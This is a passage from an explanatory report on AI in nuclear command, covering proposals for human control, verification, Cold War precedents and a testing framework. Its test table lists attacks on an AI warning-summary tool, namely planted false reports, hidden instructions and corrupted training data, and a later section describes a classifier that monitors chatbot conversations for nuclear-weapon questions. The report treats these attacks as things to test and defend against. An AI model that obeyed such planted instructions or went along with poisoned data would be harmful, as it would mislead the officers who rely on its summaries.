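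The Pentagon's argument is strongest in the missile scenario, since no government could wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. But a contract that allows any lawful use leaves the limits to the law, and section 1638 sets few that a court could enforce. A company's refusal is also a weak safeguard if the Pentagon can quickly turn to a competitor, as it did in February. Only Congress or the Pentagon itself could set a rule for all suppliers.

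### Making human control operational

Saltini and Pan argue that without benchmarks and a way to govern them, promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards.

In their October report, Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they consider destabilising, then work out how the risks would appear in each part of nuclear command. The states could discuss human control of nuclear systems separately from the long-running talks on conventional weapons. A UN study could ask governments which risks they want to address first. This would force governments to apply the word "critical" to particular tasks, such as filtering satellite alerts or ranking intelligence reports, although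 it would not settle what the word means.

They also suggest sorting uses of AI by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian products, and setting stricter requirements for the more dangerous ones. Developers could build in a way to shut a system down. Shutting down software that summarises reports would be fairly easy, because officers could go back to the originals. Shutting down software that routes launch orders would be riskier, because an enemy who triggered the shutdown could prevent retaliation. Designers would therefore need a backup that works without the AI.

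Another proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Experts believe that none are in operation yet, which should make a ban easier to accept. The ban might have to include aircraft and drones that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, to stop states from avoiding it by calling a system conventional. States could also agree on how their forces behave. Su and colleagues cite the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which set procedures for American and Soviet forces, as a model for rules on autonomous vessels that might come close to missile submarines.

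Firebreaks, a project of the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, aims to produce a list of specific policies. The organisers consider the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because it cannot prevent every kind of accident that AI might cause. Specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations first draft the options. The organisers then test them in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a fictional crisis, to see whether the options would work in the United States. Finally, they ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would suit those states, because a measure designed for a president with sole authority may not fit a country where a council decides. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funds the project.

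### Can anyone check?

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that no outsider can inspect software inside a secret system. Arms control inspectors have mostly looked for physical evidence, such as missiles, silos and nuclear material. Software leaves much less of this evidence, and engineers could change it after an inspection. To check the software properly, inspectors would need access to the command system, and they might then learn how to attack that system. Su and colleagues add that the NPT restricts what nuclear-weapon states may share with other countries.

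States have worked on similar problems before. Since 2014, a partnership of about 30 countries and the European Union has studied how to verify nuclear disarmament without full access to secret information. Its work could help with AI, although warheads, unlike algorithms, are physical objects. Close allies could go further. Su and colleagues mention, as a possible channel for checking the data behind an AI system, the 1958 agreement under which Britain and the United States share nuclear information. This might improve safety in both countries, but it would not reassure Russia or China.

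A second reply is that states could verify how a system behaves instead of inspecting its code. Other states can observe whether an autonomous vessel keeps its distance from a submarine, but not how it chose its course. A government could also describe its launch procedure and let its own legislators and cleared engineers check that the equipment follows it. Outsiders would still have to trust the government's account, but officials would find it harder to break the promise without anyone at home noticing.

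States are also more likely to keep a promise if they gain nothing by breaking it. A government that wants to keep control of its weapons already has a strong reason not to let software launch them, so a ban on automated launch may be useful even without inspections. Limits on AI in warning systems are harder to sustain. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired a BrahMos cruise missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan has endorsed human involvement in all actions critical to informing a nuclear decision, but having so little time gives it a strong incentive to let software judge whether a missile is nuclear.

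## What technical experts contribute to reducing nuclear danger

Governments can keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons only if their equipment allows it, and other countries will want some way to check that they are keeping it. Scientists and engineers worked on both problems during the Cold War, designing locks for nuclear weapons and learning to detect underground explosions on other continents. They also met colleagues from the other side when their governments had few informal contacts.

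### A lock inside the weapon

By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Europe, including on aircraft kept ready for take-off and on Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. American custodians were legally responsible for the weapons, but at some air bases they relied on allied troops to deal with intruders. An officer who wanted to use a weapon without the president's approval might have had only a few guards in his way.

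In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memo for RAND, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons. In May 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the available locks, now called permissive action links (PALs), in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). A lock might stop a single disturbed person, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, or prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis. It might also make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it, but Wiesner thought this would require the weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

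Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. On some older bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. Eight days after Wiesner's memo, Kennedy chose the widest of five options and ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands. Wiesner put the cost at about $23 million and expected installation to finish by August 1964.

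The experts deserve a good deal of credit because they had a working lock when the president wanted one, but a critical report from Congress had also helped make the problem urgent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Wiesner answered that commanders could give the code to the American custodian in an emergency. This would restore the old level of readiness but remove most of the protection, so the lock's value depended on who held the code.

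The locks also spread unevenly. A year later, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on land-based missiles until a feasibility study was ready. Bruce Blair later claimed that the launch code for those missiles had been eight zeros for years. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused permissive action links with a different kind of control. A code that every crew knew would have given no protection in either kind of device.

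### Hearing an underground test

A ban on nuclear tests is hard to negotiate if either side thinks the other could cheat by testing underground. Seismologists had to detect small explosions and tell them apart from thousands of earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake usually involves rock sliding along a fault. An earthquake therefore tends to produce stronger surface waves than an explosion that sends equally strong waves through the earth's interior.

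In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests. Within months, new American test data suggested that identifying underground explosions would be harder than the experts had thought, and a RAND physicist calculated that a large cavity could muffle an explosion. Technical knowledge helped opponents of a ban as well as its supporters. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, partly because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

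The dispute did bring seismology a lot of money, and the results mattered two decades later. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude, m, with a formula of roughly this form:

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the local rock. Many seismologists argued that rock under the main Soviet test site carried waves more efficiently than rock in Nevada, where the United States had calibrated its formula. If a was 0.3 higher at the Soviet site, American analysts would have overestimated yields by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 150-kiloton test would have looked like an illegal one of about 380 kilotons.

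In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later the US and Soviet governments measured explosions at each other's sites, and in 1990 they brought the Threshold Test Ban Treaty into force. The monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty covers the whole world, and in 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which yielded less than a kiloton. Seismologists can claim most of the credit for making secret tests hard to hide, but they could not make governments ratify the 1996 treaty. The US Senate rejected it, and it has never entered into force.

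### Scientists who kept talking

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists and other scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They came as individuals, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, which might reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, but the two governments still did not agree to ban underground tests.

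American scientists at the meetings also argued that missile defences would push the other side to build more missiles, a view that Soviet leaders at first rejected. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. Pugwash probably helped to spread the argument, but both governments also wanted to avoid an enormous expense, and American officials made the same case directly. It is therefore harder to establish how much credit Pugwash deserves than it is for the lock or the seismometer. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recommend similar meetings for AI.

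In another case, decades of expert criticism have failed to change a policy. Launch on warning has been part of American strategy since the late 1970s, and government insiders often criticized it because of the risk of accidental war, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019), but successive presidents kept the option of a prompt launch. The insiders asked presidents to give up a military option, whereas Wiesner had offered Kennedy a lock that could be opened whenever he chose.

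### A framework for testing AI in NC3

The most detailed proposal for testing AI in NC3 is *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a fellow in its policy programme. The memo proposes that STRATCOM, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices write common guidance for AI in NC3 and warhead maintenance. STRATCOM would then apply the guidance with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which already tests military AI.

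DARPA and the digital office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, as members or on a subcommittee. The council's senior officials endorse military requirements for nuclear weapons and approve trade-offs, but none of them specifically represents AI expertise.

The memo calls for three kinds of test: for invented content, for how people and software work together, and for security against attack. It does not set an order, a pass mark or a rule for stopping a deployment. The table shows what such rules might look like for an AI tool that summarises warning data for duty officers. It starts with the model alone because that test is the cheapest, and the stopping rules in the last column are illustrative.

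| Test | What the testers would do | Result that would stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or missing content | Give the tool real and simulated data, and compare each summary with the originals | Summaries hide a conflict between satellite and radar data more often than an agreed limit |
| Officers and tool together | Give tired, hurried officers a mixture of sound and faulty summaries | Officers make more serious mistakes with the tool than without it |
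| Deliberate attack | Plant false reports, hidden instructions or corrupted training data | An attacker can create or conceal a warning without the officers noticing |

The second test matters because a better model can make its users less careful. Suppose the tool makes a serious error in 1 summary out of 200, and officers catch 60 per cent of these errors. One summary in 500 then misleads a commander. A newer model makes a serious error in only 1 summary out of 1,000, but the officers now see so few errors that they catch just 10 per cent. About 1 summary in 1,100 then misleads a commander, so cutting the model's errors by four-fifths only roughly halves the number that reach a commander.

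Testers would also need to repeat the work after each update. If the Pentagon adopts new commercial models within about a month, as it plans to, testers may have time to rerun automated tests but hardly enough for realistic exercises with officers. Another weakness is that STRATCOM would help write the rules, apply them and use the software. The Nuclear Weapons Council could act as a check if it had the power to refuse a tool, but the memo does not propose giving it that power.

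The framework is still a proposal. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar recommendation after its 2026 meeting, where participants described current models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. It also wants barriers to stop a tool from drifting into more dangerous work. For example, if officers began using a maintenance assistant to assess warnings, the assistant would have to be reviewed, tested and authorised again. Such drift is plausible because, as Fujimoto and Benz note, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is one of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan for linking its command systems.

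### Reviews by outsiders

Independent reviews of nuclear safeguards already exist. In the early 1990s, a committee led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, examined the protections against unauthorised launch. The US Navy later changed its Trident submarines so that a crew needed a code from outside the submarine to launch its missiles. In the defence authorisation act for 2022, Congress ordered another independent review, covering nuclear weapons, command systems and attack warning.

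Reviewers with security clearances can find faults that outside researchers could only guess at. But the public has to trust their judgement, and a review every few decades would miss most changes to an AI system. Reviewers could examine staff as well as software. In an essay for the federation's 2026 meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment proposes widening the American programme that vets people who work with nuclear weapons. He cites public reports of people whose behaviour changed after they used AI systems.

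### A line that works in a crisis

Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages could travel. CATALINK, proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, would connect the leaders of many countries through simple, secure devices and a network designed to keep working when ordinary communications fail. It would not need AI. The older two-country links are in service, but the Federation of American Scientists still referred to CATALINK as a concept in March 2026.

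The case for a crisis communication network is fairly strong, since the median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues expected one to reduce nuclear risk considerably. Shaw and colleagues want governments to give crisis channels the same priority and investment as nuclear weapons. They also suggest using language models to find compromises that people have missed, but that work could happen outside the network, whose main virtue would be simplicity.

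A reliable line lets a government confirm who sent a message, but not whether the message is honest, and the sender still has to know what to say. Fujimoto and Benz discuss an argument by the researcher Chris Meserole that if an accident caused by military AI looked like an attack, the resulting crisis could be especially hard to calm. In the imagined crisis over the radar, if A's officers could not explain why their software had chosen that target, B might not believe the strike was a mistake or trust a promise that it would not happen again.

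### AI for checking arms control

Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts solved this problem with equipment that measured neutrons, since the two missiles' warheads were arranged differently. The equipment gave both governments an objective result and caused little disruption at the missile bases.

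AI can help with similar work by sorting satellite images, detecting new construction at missile bases, or distinguishing quarry blasts from nuclear tests in seismic data. Seismologists have already trained classifiers to tell earthquakes from explosions, but using AI analysis as formal evidence under a treaty remains mostly a research topic. There is also less to verify because New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

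Software that counts launchers for a treaty might also help an attacker find them. But an inspector can count launchers from week-old pictures, while an attacker would need to know where each launcher was within the last few minutes. States could therefore reduce this danger by sharing delayed images, or only the totals, which would not reveal where a launcher is now.

Checking the AI inside a weapon system is much harder than checking for a nuclear warhead, because inspectors have no equivalent of a neutron detector to show what a model will do. Fujimoto and Benz hope that governments could limit and monitor the computing power used for military AI, but they treat the link between computing power and danger as a hypothesis for researchers to test. The link may not hold for nuclear command, where a small classifier that mislabels a missile could be more dangerous than a very large model that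 helps mechanics.

### Detecting questions about nuclear weapons

One project has already moved from testing into use, though it concerns the spread of nuclear weapons rather than decisions to launch them. In April 2024 the NNSA began trying to get Anthropic's model Claude to reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment.

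After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate questions about building weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. The agency could not share all its secrets and the company wanted to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

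The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would include only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no errors on 80 harmless prompts, the true rate of false flags could be nearly 4 per cent.

That uncertainty matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 was concerning and that the classifier wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 1,000. About 99 per cent of its flags would be false, for the same reason that most missile alarms in peacetime would be false. Anthropic found that the classifier flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second program, which summarised groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as discussions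 of the news.

The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the company gives no error rates for real conversations. It described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic. The classifier does not monitor other companies' models. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but those companies would be free to ignore it.

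Anyone trying to build a bomb would still need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Shaw and colleagues report that several of the experts they interviewed feared AI could make secret enrichment easier. Fuelling one large power reactor for a year takes many times the enrichment work needed for a single bomb, so a secret plant could be much smaller than a commercial one. A classifier might block some advice useful to such a project, which would take months or years. It would not help with a false alarm in a state that already has nuclear weapons, where leaders have only minutes to correct a mistake.

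### AI developers and nuclear operators

Participants in the federation's 2026 meeting described a translation problem between people who build AI and people who understand nuclear operations. Each group can misjudge the other's field. Officials in Washington, for example, often invoke the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, although private companies build most of the leading systems and the government cannot control them through secrecy. Fujimoto and Benz, writing for a machine learning conference, say Petrov disobeyed a procedure that would have led to a nuclear counterattack, which overstates his place in the chain of command.

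Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control. They argue that diplomats cannot write enforceable limits until someone defines dangerous capabilities and finds a way to measure them. The history of seismology supports their argument, since test-ban negotiators needed to know what a monitoring network could detect. But seismologists could study seismic waves that crossed borders, while AI researchers have neither access to nuclear command software nor an agreed way to measure how it will behave.

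Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that inspections can expose military weaknesses, and that some critics think arms control cannot resolve the conflicts that make states arm themselves. The ban on biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because the same research serves both medicine and war, and many private laboratories conduct it. AI may be even harder to inspect. For now, AI researchers could probably contribute more by designing tests with nuclear operators than by drafting a treaty whose terms no one could check.

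The two groups have some contact. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and staff from Scale AI reviewed the technical primer by Mishra and Reiner. Shaw and colleagues propose including AI companies in frequent war games, so that their engineers could see how a crisis unfolds and officials could learn what the technology can do. For secret systems, some of those engineers would need security clearances, and their former colleagues could not check their conclusions.

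Much of this work relies on a few donors. Longview Philanthropy paid for the primer, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the federation's meeting. Both support work on catastrophic risks, so researchers may find it easier to get money to study AI's dangers than to study a routine maintenance tool that would make an accident less likely. The primer and the federation's report both say their conclusions do not necessarily reflect the funders' views.

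Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* (2025) announces a wider contract with one of the NNSA's laboratories. The NNSA thus helps to judge the safety of a model that one of its laboratories buys. The tests may still be sound, and a buyer has good reason to want a safe product. But Anthropic benefits from publishing good results, and outsiders cannot repeat tests that rely on secret information. A reviewer with the necessary clearances and no stake in the contract could check the classifier's errors and the NNSA's choice of tests.
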